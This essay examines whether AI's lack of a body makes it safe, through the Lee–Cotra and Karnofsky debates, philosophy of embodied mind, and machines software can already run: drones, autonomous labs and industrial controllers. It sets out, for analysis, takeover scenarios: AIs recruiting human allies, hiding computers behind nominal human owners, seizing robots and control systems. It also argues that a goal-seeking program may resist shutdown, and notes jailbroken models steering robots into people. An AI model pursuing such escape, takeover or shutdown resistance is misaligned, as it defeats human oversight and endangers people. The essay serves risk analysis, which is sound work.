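# Do robots end the argument that AI is safe because it has no body?

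## The objection that AI has no body, and when it would stop holding

Some researchers and writers fear that a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI), one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. The embodiment objection is that these fears go too far because AI has no body. It is software on computers in data centres, and people own the buildings, repair the power lines and staff the armies.

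The objection has two versions. In the practical version, AI lacks the physical means to carry out what it might want. In the constitutive version, having a living or sensing body is part of having a mind or goals. Better robots bear most directly on the practical version because they could supply the missing physical means, and many engineers are trying to build them. The practical version may therefore hold only for a time, and much of its worth depends on how long.

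An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm. A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and two legs, which lets it work in places designed for people. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. A robot foundation model is a large model that engineers train on broad data and then use, often after further training, to control robots on many tasks. The physical bottleneck is the limit that scarce or clumsy actuators put on what an AI can bring about without people who are willing to help.

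### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the practical version runs as follows.

1. To destroy or permanently overpower humanity, an AI must act on the physical world at scale.
2. It can do so only through people who cooperate.
3. This will stay true for as long as the danger matters.

So the warnings of catastrophe overstate the risk.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Every dictator has also needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and many have had it. An AI's need for human help protects us only if that help is hard to get, or if the helpers quit once they see what they are part of. Premise 2 needs an extra assumption of this kind, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

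The word "cooperate" is also ambiguous. A reader commenting on Understanding AI, the newsletter of the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, gave the example of Amazon warehouse workers, who pick and pack items as software directs without knowing what an order is for. If such unwitting work counts as cooperation, premise 2 is easier to believe but much less comforting. If only knowing cooperation counts, premise 2 is already false for small acts, and the argument depends on how much an AI could do before the people involved realized what they were helping it do.

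### Who holds which premise

Lee comes closest to defending the whole argument, and he has done so for more than a decade. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported on an essay he had written for the news site Vox, partly in reply to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Lee wrote that any plausible plan for taking over the world "would require the cooperation of thousands of ...", which is premise 2. He also made the extra assumption that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at recruiting people for an evil plot.

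Lee supported premise 3 by arguing that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably will continue to. He thought robots able to build and fix all the world's machines would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them, and so on without end. But a population of robots that could repair one another would need no further layer of robots, just as doctors, who are also complex, can treat other doctors. Lee partly concedes this when he says that evolution solved the problem with the cell, a relatively simple unit that copies itself. That leaves the claim that engineers are nowhere near building such a population, which is a forecast and could turn out wrong.

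Lee has since estimated when AI could keep itself going with no people at all. He debated the question in the magazine Asterisk with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee based his view mostly on his experience reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots. He thinks such technologies always take longer than people expect.

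More recently, he reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He accepted that AI may soon raise serious questions, but called the step from superhuman intelligence to power over the physical world the weakest part of the book's case. A rogue AI, he wrote, would begin at a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. He compared it to the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park, who helped to win a war but ended it with no great political power, because governments controlled the resources that made their ideas useful. The comparison shows that brilliance does not turn into power by itself. It is weaker evidence about an agent that seeks power, since Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing were not seeking it.

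Other sceptics accept less of the argument than their conclusions might suggest. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asserts something close to premise 1. He attacks "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. He argues that cells take days or years to show the result of an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Without experiments and prototypes, Kelly writes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". None of this implies that an AI needs willing people. An AI with its own laboratory robots would meet Kelly's requirement, although the slowness of cells would still hold it back. His essay therefore supports the physical premise and a slower pace, but doesn't address premise 2.

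Sarah Constantin reached a similar position from the opposite direction in *Rethinking AI*. She no longer doubted that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, but she still held that mastery of the physical world "must flow through interaction with the physical world". That view is also related to premise 1, and robots could provide the interaction.

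Few people dispute Premise 1. Even those who fear an AI takeover mean something physical by it. But "at scale" describes the size of the effect, not how many people or machines it takes to cause it. A weapon that spreads or multiplies can give a small physical act a very large effect.

A person can also doubt that AI will cause extinction without accepting the embodiment objection. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he does not think AI threatens human extinction, but he does worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics. One of his reasons is that they affect the world "in a direct, physical manner". The other is what he calls class breaks, where one flaw lets an attacker into every system of a given type. Schneier thinks the danger comes from the machines already connected to computers, which is nearly the reverse of premise 2.

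### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early answer to the objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He put aside whether AIs would want to fight humanity and asked only whether they could win. He assumed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, not one with superhuman intelligence.

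Karnofsky's argument rests on how many copies of such a system could run. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use that power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He estimates that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He took the computing requirements from an earlier report by Cotra and assumed the system would arrive around 2036, so the figures are best read as an illustration of scale.

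He argued that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He compared them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He argued that we should worry about those humans, and so should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

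Only the part of this reply about operating robots challenges premise 2 itself. The parts about recruiting allies and paying for help challenge the extra assumption that people would refuse. The analogy is persuasive about reach, since money and messages can be sent over long distances. But people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, out of our range, whereas AIs would run on servers on Earth that people supply with electricity and can switch off. Karnofsky knew this and dealt with it separately, in an appendix he called "necessarily speculative". He argued there that a large population of AIs could probably find some property and computers safe from shutdown, for instance through human allies who would be the owners on paper.

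Lee answered Karnofsky in the comments under his own article at Understanding AI. He could not accept that AIs would build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. Building on a deserted island would require ports and airports first. Small hidden workshops might make small arms, but a global war takes heavier equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

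This is a good answer if the AI starts with nothing and has to arm itself in secret. It also clarifies the extra assumption, which requires only that people notice and talk, not that they be incorruptible. The answer is weaker against the scenario Karnofsky thought most likely, in which companies and governments use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps let it run large numbers of robots and weapons. The factories would then have permits and the robots would have lawful owners, so local planning officers would not stop the AI from taking over machines that people had built for their own reasons, though doing so may still be hard.

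Some of Lee's readers saw that premise 2 might then hold only if people chose to keep it true. One proposed banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and other robots, so that the machines would still depend on people. Another objected that preventing AI from acting in the physical world would sacrifice a great deal of productivity to avoid a risk that Lee considers small.

### Three events that "AI gets bodies" can mean

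Robots could undo the argument in two ways. If software can already do enough with existing machines, premise 2 is false now. If it cannot, premise 2 may be true today but become false later, and then premise 3 is false unless the danger has passed by then. People who disagree about which is the case often have different events in mind.

AI can already operate some machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* describes current language models that watch a scene and choose the next action for a robot arm or a drone. However, quick, dexterous work needs a fast control loop, and the same essay says the large models that supply the judgement are too slow to run it. So the word "only" in premise 2 is no longer literally true. Whether AI can act at scale through these machines depends on which machines it can operate and what they can reach.

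The objection could also stop holding if AI could do most manual work, which would take many robots that can handle unfamiliar objects and places. A single capable prototype would change little. In the debate with Cotra, Lee guessed it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. A misaligned AI would not automatically control even a fleet of that size, since the owners might notice a takeover and cut the power. But an AI that did control the fleet would no longer have to persuade people to do manual work for it.

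The last possibility is that AI no longer needs people for anything, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. She considers it a late milestone, and thinks AIs would have to reach it before they could cause human extinction. An AI that still depended on people to run its power stations would soon lose power if it killed them.

Premise 1 covers both destroying humanity and overpowering it. An AI that still needed human labour could not kill everyone and survive for long, but it could in principle rule over people who kept working because they were deceived or afraid. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical task an AI dictates, so that the AI still depends on their bodies but no longer on their expertise. Lee agreed that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people at reasonable cost, although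 he hoped nobody would put up with it. He also thought it would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra had suggested a thousand.

### How long the danger matters

Premise 3 therefore depends on its last few words, "for as long as the danger matters". The safety-relevant timescale is the period in which AI could become capable of acting against people and people could still build safeguards, such as reliable ways to give an AI the goals its developers intend, to catch it when it pursues other goals, and to shut it down. If the physical bottleneck outlasts this period, premise 3 is true and the objection holds. If robots arrive sooner, the objection holds at first but fails while the danger still matters.

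Whether robotics is slow therefore depends on how quickly AI and its safeguards develop. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI becomes capable of acting against people in 10 years and that good safeguards take another 15. The robotics bottleneck would then have to last 25 years from today. Lee's median of 50 years would be long enough, but Cotra's forecast of 10 would be 15 years too short.

Cotra and Lee disagree more about AI's physical capabilities than about its intelligence. Cotra reminded Lee that he had said he would not be surprised if the cognitive abilities needed for self-sufficient AI existed within ten years. If they did, and his median for full independence were also right, AI would have the necessary intelligence for about four decades but not the physical means to do without us. On Cotra's forecast, the intelligence and the physical means could arrive almost together. Lee's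 50 years is his estimate for when AI will need nobody, and the physical limits would start to ease well before then, so even his forecast should not count as 50 years of protection.

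## Lacking a body as a tool and lacking a body as a condition of mind

The forecasts by Lee and Cotra are relevant only to the practical version. Someone who holds the constitutive version could expect a billion cheap robots by 2040 and still not worry about them, because the AI running them would not want anything. On this view, wanting power requires a mind, and a mind requires the right kind of body. A program has no such body, so it will never try to overpower us.

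The two versions fail under different conditions. The practical version, which treats a body as a tool, fails once an AI can get enough physical work done without willing people, whether or not the AI has a mind. The number of robots makes no difference to the constitutive version, which treats a body as a condition of mind. It fails if its theory of mind is wrong or if engineers build even one machine with the right kind of body. Even if it holds, we can conclude that we are safe only if we also assume that a system needs a mind to do this sort of harm.

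A machine can therefore be evidence against one version of the argument but not the other. Xenobots, which the magazine FARSIGHT describes as biological robots based on living cells, come closer than any humanoid robot to having the living body that some philosophers say a mind requires, but they could not overpower anyone. A warehouse full of robot arms run by scheduling software has plenty of physical power, but hardly anyone would say it has a mind.

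### What counts as a body

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), by the computer scientist Tom Ziemke, sorts ideas of what makes a mind embodied into six kinds. The loosest is structural coupling. He quotes Quick and colleagues' definition, which counts a system as embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the state of the other. Their example is an outcrop of granite on the Antarctic tundra, which the wind buffets and which diverts the wind in turn. A language model on a server also qualifies, since what people type changes its state and what it writes changes what people do. If this is all that embodiment takes, AI is already embodied, and the constitutive version of the argument rests on a false premise.

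Ziemke's other notions of embodiment are stricter. Historical embodiment requires a past in which the system and its surroundings shaped each other. Physical embodiment requires a physical body, which even tables and chairs have. Organismoid embodiment requires a body with roughly the form and senses of an animal, such as a humanoid robot's, and organismic embodiment requires a living body. Social embodiment concerns the role of posture and facial expression in interactions between people. He left open whether a machine could have it.

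The constitutive version needs a definition of embodiment that includes people but excludes granite and language models. Its defenders have mostly proposed one of two requirements for a mind. The sensorimotor form requires a loop of sensing and acting, in which what a system does changes what it senses next. The organismic form requires a living body that must keep itself going. Ziemke found it hard to distinguish sensors and motors from the other channels through which a system and its surroundings affect each other, which is a serious problem for the sensorimotor form.

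### A loop of sensing and acting

Much of the case for the sensorimotor form starts from a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

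In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols. He thought some symbols had to get their meaning directly from the senses. A system would first form iconic representations, which are analog copies of the shapes that objects such as horses project onto the eye. It could compare these to judge how alike two views are. It would then learn a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. The word "horse" would get its meaning from this representation. Other words could get theirs by combining words that already have meaning, as when "zebra" is defined as a horse with stripes.

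On this account, engineers cannot finish a symbol program first and add a camera afterwards. Harnad argued that most of the problem is picking out the things the symbols stand for, which a camera does not do.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position from engineering. In "Intelligence without Representation" he argued that researchers should build complete mobile robots that respond directly to what they sense, without the detailed inner model of the world that earlier programs consulted before acting. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, cared more about the shape of the body. In a 1996 passage that Ziemke quotes, he pointed out that a neural network has no up or down, front or back, or inside or outside. He called the odds against such a network generalising as people do "overwhelming".

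Dreyfus was making a prediction about performance, and its broad form has not held up well. Language models with no body write working software and discuss almost any subject. But he was also talking about learning to cope in the human world, and physical surroundings have proved much harder for machines to handle than conversation.

A body can reduce the computation some tasks require. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot whose builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing alone reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right sound frequencies. In New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*, Cecilia Laschi, who builds soft robots, makes the same point about the human knee, which gives a little on uneven ground, so the brain has less to work out. But the constitutive version depends on the much stronger claim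 that no amount of computation could make up for lacking a body.

Recent defenders of the sensorimotor form tend to accept that language models perform well but deny that they understand. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that ChatGPT does not understand because it has no direct sensory contact with the things its words refer to. Its words depend on other words, and those ultimately depend on people who have seen and handled the things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of grounding: perceptual (through sensing and acting), causal (through reliable channels of information from the world), and social (through membership of a community whose speakers give reasons and answer for what they assert). It argues that language models have only the grounding that people supply to them, and so avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving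 it.

But a loop of sensing and acting doesn't need a robot. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which researchers could study complete agents. Andrew Philippides, a professor of bio-robotics at the University of Sussex, told FARSIGHT that a body isn't important for a machine to be in an environment and aware of it. An AI agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries again seems to have such a loop. If that loop counts, some of today's software already meets the condition, and the sensorimotor form gives no reason to think such software is mindless.

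Searle argued that giving a computer a body would not make it understand anything. Critics at Yale had suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see through and arms and legs to move. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he knows neither fact and still understands nothing. Harnad could reply that meaning depends on analog copies, which a man who only shuffles symbols leaves out. But present-day robots turn camera images into numbers and do arithmetic on them, and a man with a rulebook could in principle do that too. So if Searle's argument works, it applies to dexterous robots as much as to clumsy ones.

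The loop might also give a system intelligence or goals without giving it everything we mean by a mind. Vincent Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, thought Brooks's approach was promising for fully intelligent agents, but not for conscious ones. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, hold that a creature can fail by its own standard when its ways of sensing and acting, which depend on one another, are no longer coordinated. Their main example is the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place reaches there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere. It isn't obvious why a robot would have to be alive to have this kind of organisation.

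### A living body with something to lose

The organismic form owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that a living thing, unlike a stone, continues to exist only by constantly taking in new matter to replace the matter it is made of. It dies if it stops, so its existence depends on what it does, and things around it can be good or bad for it.

Ziemke describes a more technical account by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic, or self-producing, system is a network of processes that make the components that carry them out, as a living cell does. Cars and robots are allopoietic, because processes outside them make their parts. Jakob von Uexküll, an earlier theoretical biologist, had made a similar distinction. People assemble a machine from finished parts, whereas an organism begins as a whole and grows its parts.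 He concluded that a machine follows the rules of the people who built it rather than its own.

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela later wrote with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, does not fit neatly under either form. In a line Ziemke quotes, they wrote that knowledge depends on a world "inseparable from our bodies, our language, and our social history". On this view a history of bodily activity is essential, but it is less clear that metabolism is.

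Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010) asked what such ideas would mean for machines. He defined the autonomy of a cognitive system as operational closure, which roughly means that its processes depend on one another and together sustain the system. Such autonomy lets a system regulate its dealings with the world by its own norms. But he also asked whether habits, and not only the organisms that have them, could be autonomous. If they can, the organismic form weakens, since a robot might have habits without a metabolism.

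In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a class of robots that would have to keep their own internal state within safe limits, as an animal regulates its temperature. They suggested that such machines might come to care about what they do. A sceptic can answer that the designer, not the machine, has decided what counts as safe. Ziemke argued similarly that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, but he did not rule out future artificial systems that produce themselves, perhaps from self-repairing materials.

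Most of the recent argument has been about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for it. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* presents one consideration behind this view, which is that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. O'Connor's title and that of Gardels (2026), *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, both make a stronger claim than Seth's paper does. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical response, notes that he leaves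 room for conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is sympathetic to the approach but objects that most of the properties Seth examines might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. A contributor to the forum thread *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* grants that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but asks whether a simulated calculator adds numbers, which it does. To apply the hurricane example to AI, we would already need to know whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

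None of this settles whether an AI could have goals. Someone might agree that only living things are conscious and still think a program can pursue a goal in every sense that matters to the people in its way.

### Four cases

The practical version, the sensorimotor form and the organismic form come apart when we ask the same questions about some particular agents.

| Case | Physical means without willing people? | A loop of sensing and acting? | A living body that must keep itself going? |
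|---|---|---|---|
| A language model drives a humanoid for an hour | One machine, for an hour | Yes, but a brief one | No |
| A person steers a humanoid | No, the operator must be willing | Only through the operator | Only the operator's |
| A robot must protect its own failing parts | Some, if it can do its own repairs | Yes | Disputed |
| A paralysed person commands others | No | Only on a loose reading | Yes |

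A language model that drives a humanoid for an hour can open doors and lift things without asking anyone, so the practical version of the argument is a little weaker. But it is one robot, and people still charge and repair it. Under the sensorimotor form, if being in a loop is enough for a mind, the model gains one when someone connects the robot and loses it an hour later. That is odd, because the same model could be making the same plans before and after. If the loop must have shaped the system, as in historical embodiment, then the model's training matters far more than the hour. A model that had learned from recordings of other robots would be a borderline case, because most of the sensing and acting in its history would have been done by others. The organismic form is easier to apply, because the model is unaffected if the humanoid's battery dies.

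When a person steers the humanoid, it may look much more capable, but an AI gains nothing, because the operator can refuse to help it. Searle considered a similar case, in which a man inside a robot produces its behaviour by following rules. If we learned this, he wrote, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy" and stop crediting it with a mind. Searle's man does not know what the symbols do, whereas a real operator sees through the robot's cameras and means to move its arm. The mind at work is therefore the operator's, and it has a living body in another room. The hardware still matters to the practical version of the argument, since software might one day send the same commands.

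The hardest case is a robot that must protect its own failing parts. Suppose its joints wear out, and it has to rest them, avoid falls and fit replacements or stop working for good. Man and Damasio might see the beginnings of concern in it. It does not meet Maturana and Varela's definition, because a factory made the joints and the robot only looks after them. That answer gets weaker the more of its own parts the robot can make, and so does the practical version of the argument, which relies on people to do the repairs.

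A paralysed person who commands others has little use of their body as a tool, but can still be very powerful, and therefore dangerous, because people obey. Such a person clearly has a mind, which is a problem for the sensorimotor form of the argument. A defender could appeal to the years when the person moved freely, but that would exclude someone paralysed from birth. It seems better to count giving orders and hearing the results as a loop of sensing and acting. But then a language model that sends instructions and reads the replies has such a loop too.

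So capable robots would answer the practical version of the argument if there were enough of them and they could keep one another running. They might meet the requirement of the sensorimotor version, though software may not need robots to meet it. The usual kind of robot, built in a factory from finished parts, would not answer the organismic version.

Self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, would defeat the practical version of the argument and might also put the organismic version in doubt. It would include robots that make robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip factories they need. Each robot would still be allopoietic, but the system as a whole would produce the components that produce it, which is close to Maturana and Varela's definition of a living thing. They also required such a system to maintain itself as a unity distinct from its surroundings, and a defender of the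 organismic version could deny that a scattered industry does that.

### Whether a machine without a mind is less dangerous

Suppose the organismic form is true, and no program has goals or concerns of its own. That lowers the risk only if a system without them cannot do the same damage. Searle insisted that a thermostat has no beliefs, but a thermostat beside a draughty window will still overheat the house. A system that searches many possible actions for those that produce a given result could do far more damage without having any more of a mind than a thermostat.

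The Chinese room argument doesn't show that AI is safe either. The man in the room answers as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese. An AI in his position could write a persuasive lie or give orders to a factory as effectively as someone who understood them, so it could be dangerous by working around the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

Von Uexküll's view that the rules a machine follows always belong to people is less reassuring than it seems, because the worry about misaligned AI is largely that people will build systems without foreseeing what those systems will do. He also assumed that a machine's rules stay fixed until a person changes them, but Ziemke points out that robots that learn and evolve no longer fit that assumption.

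The organismic form might help in one respect. An animal fights for its life because it has a life to lose, and a program with nothing at stake would not have that motive to resist being switched off. But even with nothing at stake, a program that chooses its actions for their results may resist, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

To offer more reassurance than this, a defender would have to claim that AI without a living body will always be bad at planning or at persuading people. Dreyfus made predictions of this sort. Seth does not need to, because he treats intelligence and consciousness as separate matters, asking whether AI could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious". People may also respond to a machine as if it had a mind even if it has none. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, expects machines that seem as though they could be conscious,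 whether or not they are, and thinks we may have them already. Someone who believes that a machine is suffering might hesitate to turn it off or agree to help it.

Bongard reverses the embodiment objection, telling FARSIGHT that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe" because it has no "skin in the game". He argues that an AI cannot understand cause and effect very well unless it can push against the world and have the world push back, so an AI without a body will come to wrong conclusions. He also thinks a machine that does not realise it may be at risk is dangerous.

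He may well be right that physical experience of cause and effect would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make a misaligned AI better at achieving its goals. His point about fragility is weaker because it conflates care for oneself with care for others. People have bodies that can be hurt, and they still start wars. A robot that protects its failing joints might be careful on the stairs, but it might also resist being dismantled. It would then have a motive for self-preservation, and the absence of that motive was the only reassuring thing about the organismic form.

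Bongard nevertheless favours "the breakneck development" of embodied AI, because he thinks people have to see how frightening it is before they can put the right checks in place. That could work while robots are few and easy to stop. If the checks came only after robots were common, his policy would have removed the physical bottleneck before anyone had found another safeguard to replace it.

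## Drones, remote laboratories and industrial controls that software can already operate

Engineers have been connecting machines to computers for decades, and software can already do a good deal with some of them. This counts against the second premise of the embodiment objection, that an AI can act on the physical world at scale only through people who cooperate.

Four measures help show how useful such a machine would be to an AI. The first is the range of physical tasks it can do. The second is how long it can run before someone has to load, refuel or repair it. The third is how many are in service where software can reach them. The fourth is how quickly people could stop it once they noticed something wrong, and how much they would lose by doing so.

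A high score on one measure means little on its own. Dishwashers are common, and many now connect to the Internet, but they can only wash dishes that someone has loaded.

| Class | Range of tasks | Freedom from human hands | Number in service | Ease of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Low: they watch, carry light loads and strike | Low to medium: people load, launch and repair most of them | High | High before launch, lower in flight |
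| Remote and self-driving laboratories | Medium: many experiments, but nothing outside the laboratory | Medium: robots run the experiment, staff supply and maintain them | Low | High: staff are in the building |
| Networked industrial controls | Low for each controller, wide across all of them | High for hours or days, low over months | High | Medium: outsiders are easy to disconnect, but a plant is costly to stop |
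| People hired online | High | None | High on paper, with little proven work | High: they can refuse or quit |

These scores are rough judgements. They assume an AI already controls the machine, either because the owner gave it control or because it broke in.

### Drones

An AI directing a drone has to supply little more than a destination, because other software keeps the drone steady and steers it. The flight controller steadies the drone without a large AI model, by reading motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusting the speed of each rotor. Slower navigation software works out the drone's position from satellite signals and steers it along a list of points on a map. If someone jams those signals, the software can estimate the position from a camera, by following how the ground moves between frames or by matching the view to stored images.

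Targeting also requires few decisions from the person or program controlling the drone. An image-recognition model marks objects that look like vehicles or people. The person or program picks one, and tracking software keeps it in the centre of the picture while the drone flies towards it. In the war in Ukraine, some attack drones fly the last stretch this way after a pilot has chosen the target, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

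Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, wrote that people had already designed and deployed AI-controlled drones to kill, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Their paper is mainly about civilian machines, and its account of military ones may already be out of date. Civilian drones inspect power lines, survey crops and deliver small parcels, often with software flying the drone while a person supervises.

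Most of the remaining human work happens on the ground. Someone has to charge the batteries, attach the parcel or the explosive, put the drone where it can take off, and replace broken rotors. Docking stations let some inspection drones land, recharge and take off again without a crew. Attack drones that destroy themselves on impact still need people, because someone has to prepare a new drone for each attack.

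Drones score best on number in service, since Ukraine's government puts the country's yearly output in the millions. But software can't use a drone until someone unpacks it, so an AI could seize far fewer at any one moment than the production figures suggest. A crew that suspects something is wrong can also refuse to launch. Jamming may not bring down a drone that is already in the air and navigating on its own. A small drone's battery usually lasts less than an hour, but that is long enough for it to hurt people.

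Perlo and colleagues point to similar concerns about other machines on sale, including four-legged robots and driver-assistance systems. When a language model directs a robot, people can sometimes get the model to ignore its safety rules, as they do with chatbots, and research suggests that they could then make the robot deliberately run into someone. The danger in that case comes from the person giving the orders, but the case also shows that the model's safety rules are a weak barrier between a command and a physical act. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier argued more broadly that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in Internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of the risks of robot soldiers already exist in autonomous weapons.

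### Remote and self-driving laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. When an AI also chooses the experiments, researchers often call the laboratory self-driving or autonomous. An early example was Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and described in 2023. It looked up how to perform two well-known chemical reactions and wrote code that made a liquid-handling robot carry them out, though people still moved the plates that held the samples.

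Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and OpenAI later automated much more of the process. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how an order became an experiment.

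GPT-5 first planned what would go into the 384 tiny wells of a plastic plate. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus some wells for comparison. A checking program then rejected any design that was badly specified or that the equipment could not carry out. Ginkgo's software translated the approved design into instructions for the instruments, which each sat on a separate cart with a robot arm. The arms moved plates in and out of the instruments, and a track carried the plates between carts. The robots added the ingredients, kept the plate at the right temperature and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries and designed the next batch.

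Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the totals at more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was GPT-5's own work. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave very different results, so people reformulated some of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They bought extra chemicals GPT-5 suggested, but could not find a supplier for most of the enzymes it proposed. After the third round, they changed the DNA that encoded the protein and improved how they prepared the cell contents. They then gave GPT-5 a computer, access to the web and the paper describing the earlier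 record. Performance jumped in the next round, and both sets of changes probably contributed.

The $422 figure also comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes when they retested the best mixtures, so robots alone did not produce it. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre. The earlier record mixture did about as badly in such plates, so comparing the two is fair.

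The staff routinely prepared, loaded and unloaded the chemicals and supplies. OpenAI acknowledged that people also had to improve the protocols, and that the work covered one protein and one way of making it. An AI in this position cannot use a chemical that nobody has loaded, and the staff can stop an experiment by not restocking. The AI also has to wait for the reactions, which ran for about 20 hours. This supports Kevin Kelly's point that biology limits how fast experiments can go, although running many plates at once makes up for some of the delay.

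Self-driving laboratories matter despite their small number because some biological products can multiply. The checking program tested whether a design was valid and feasible, not whether it was safe. OpenAI wrote that the results may have implications for biosecurity and that it assesses such risks separately.

### Networked industrial controls

A programmable logic controller is a small, sturdy computer that runs machinery. At a waterworks, for example, it might check the level in a tank many times a second, starting a pump when the water falls below one mark and stopping it when the water reaches a higher one. Anyone who can change the program, or just the two marks, can change what the pump does. The pump is already installed and powered, so an intruder can control it without bringing any hardware.

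Owners can also give AI such control. Google reported in 2018 that it had let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in several of its data centres, with operators able to take over. Owners have good reasons to do this, and each time they do, there is more machinery that software can operate without breaking into anything.

SecurityWeek's *Canada Says Hackers Tampered With ICS at Water Facility* reports that 100,000 or more industrial control devices worldwide are exposed to the Internet, and that many of them are easy to hack. Not all of them necessarily control something dangerous, since the category includes ordinary building-management systems.

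Official warnings show that intruders have used this access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) reports several recent incidents, and Meridian Source's *Canada’s Cyber Centre warns of hacktivists targeting water, energy systems* describes three of them. Someone interfered with water pressure at a facility and affected service to a community. Someone else manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms. On a farm, an intruder changed the temperature and humidity in a silo for drying grain.

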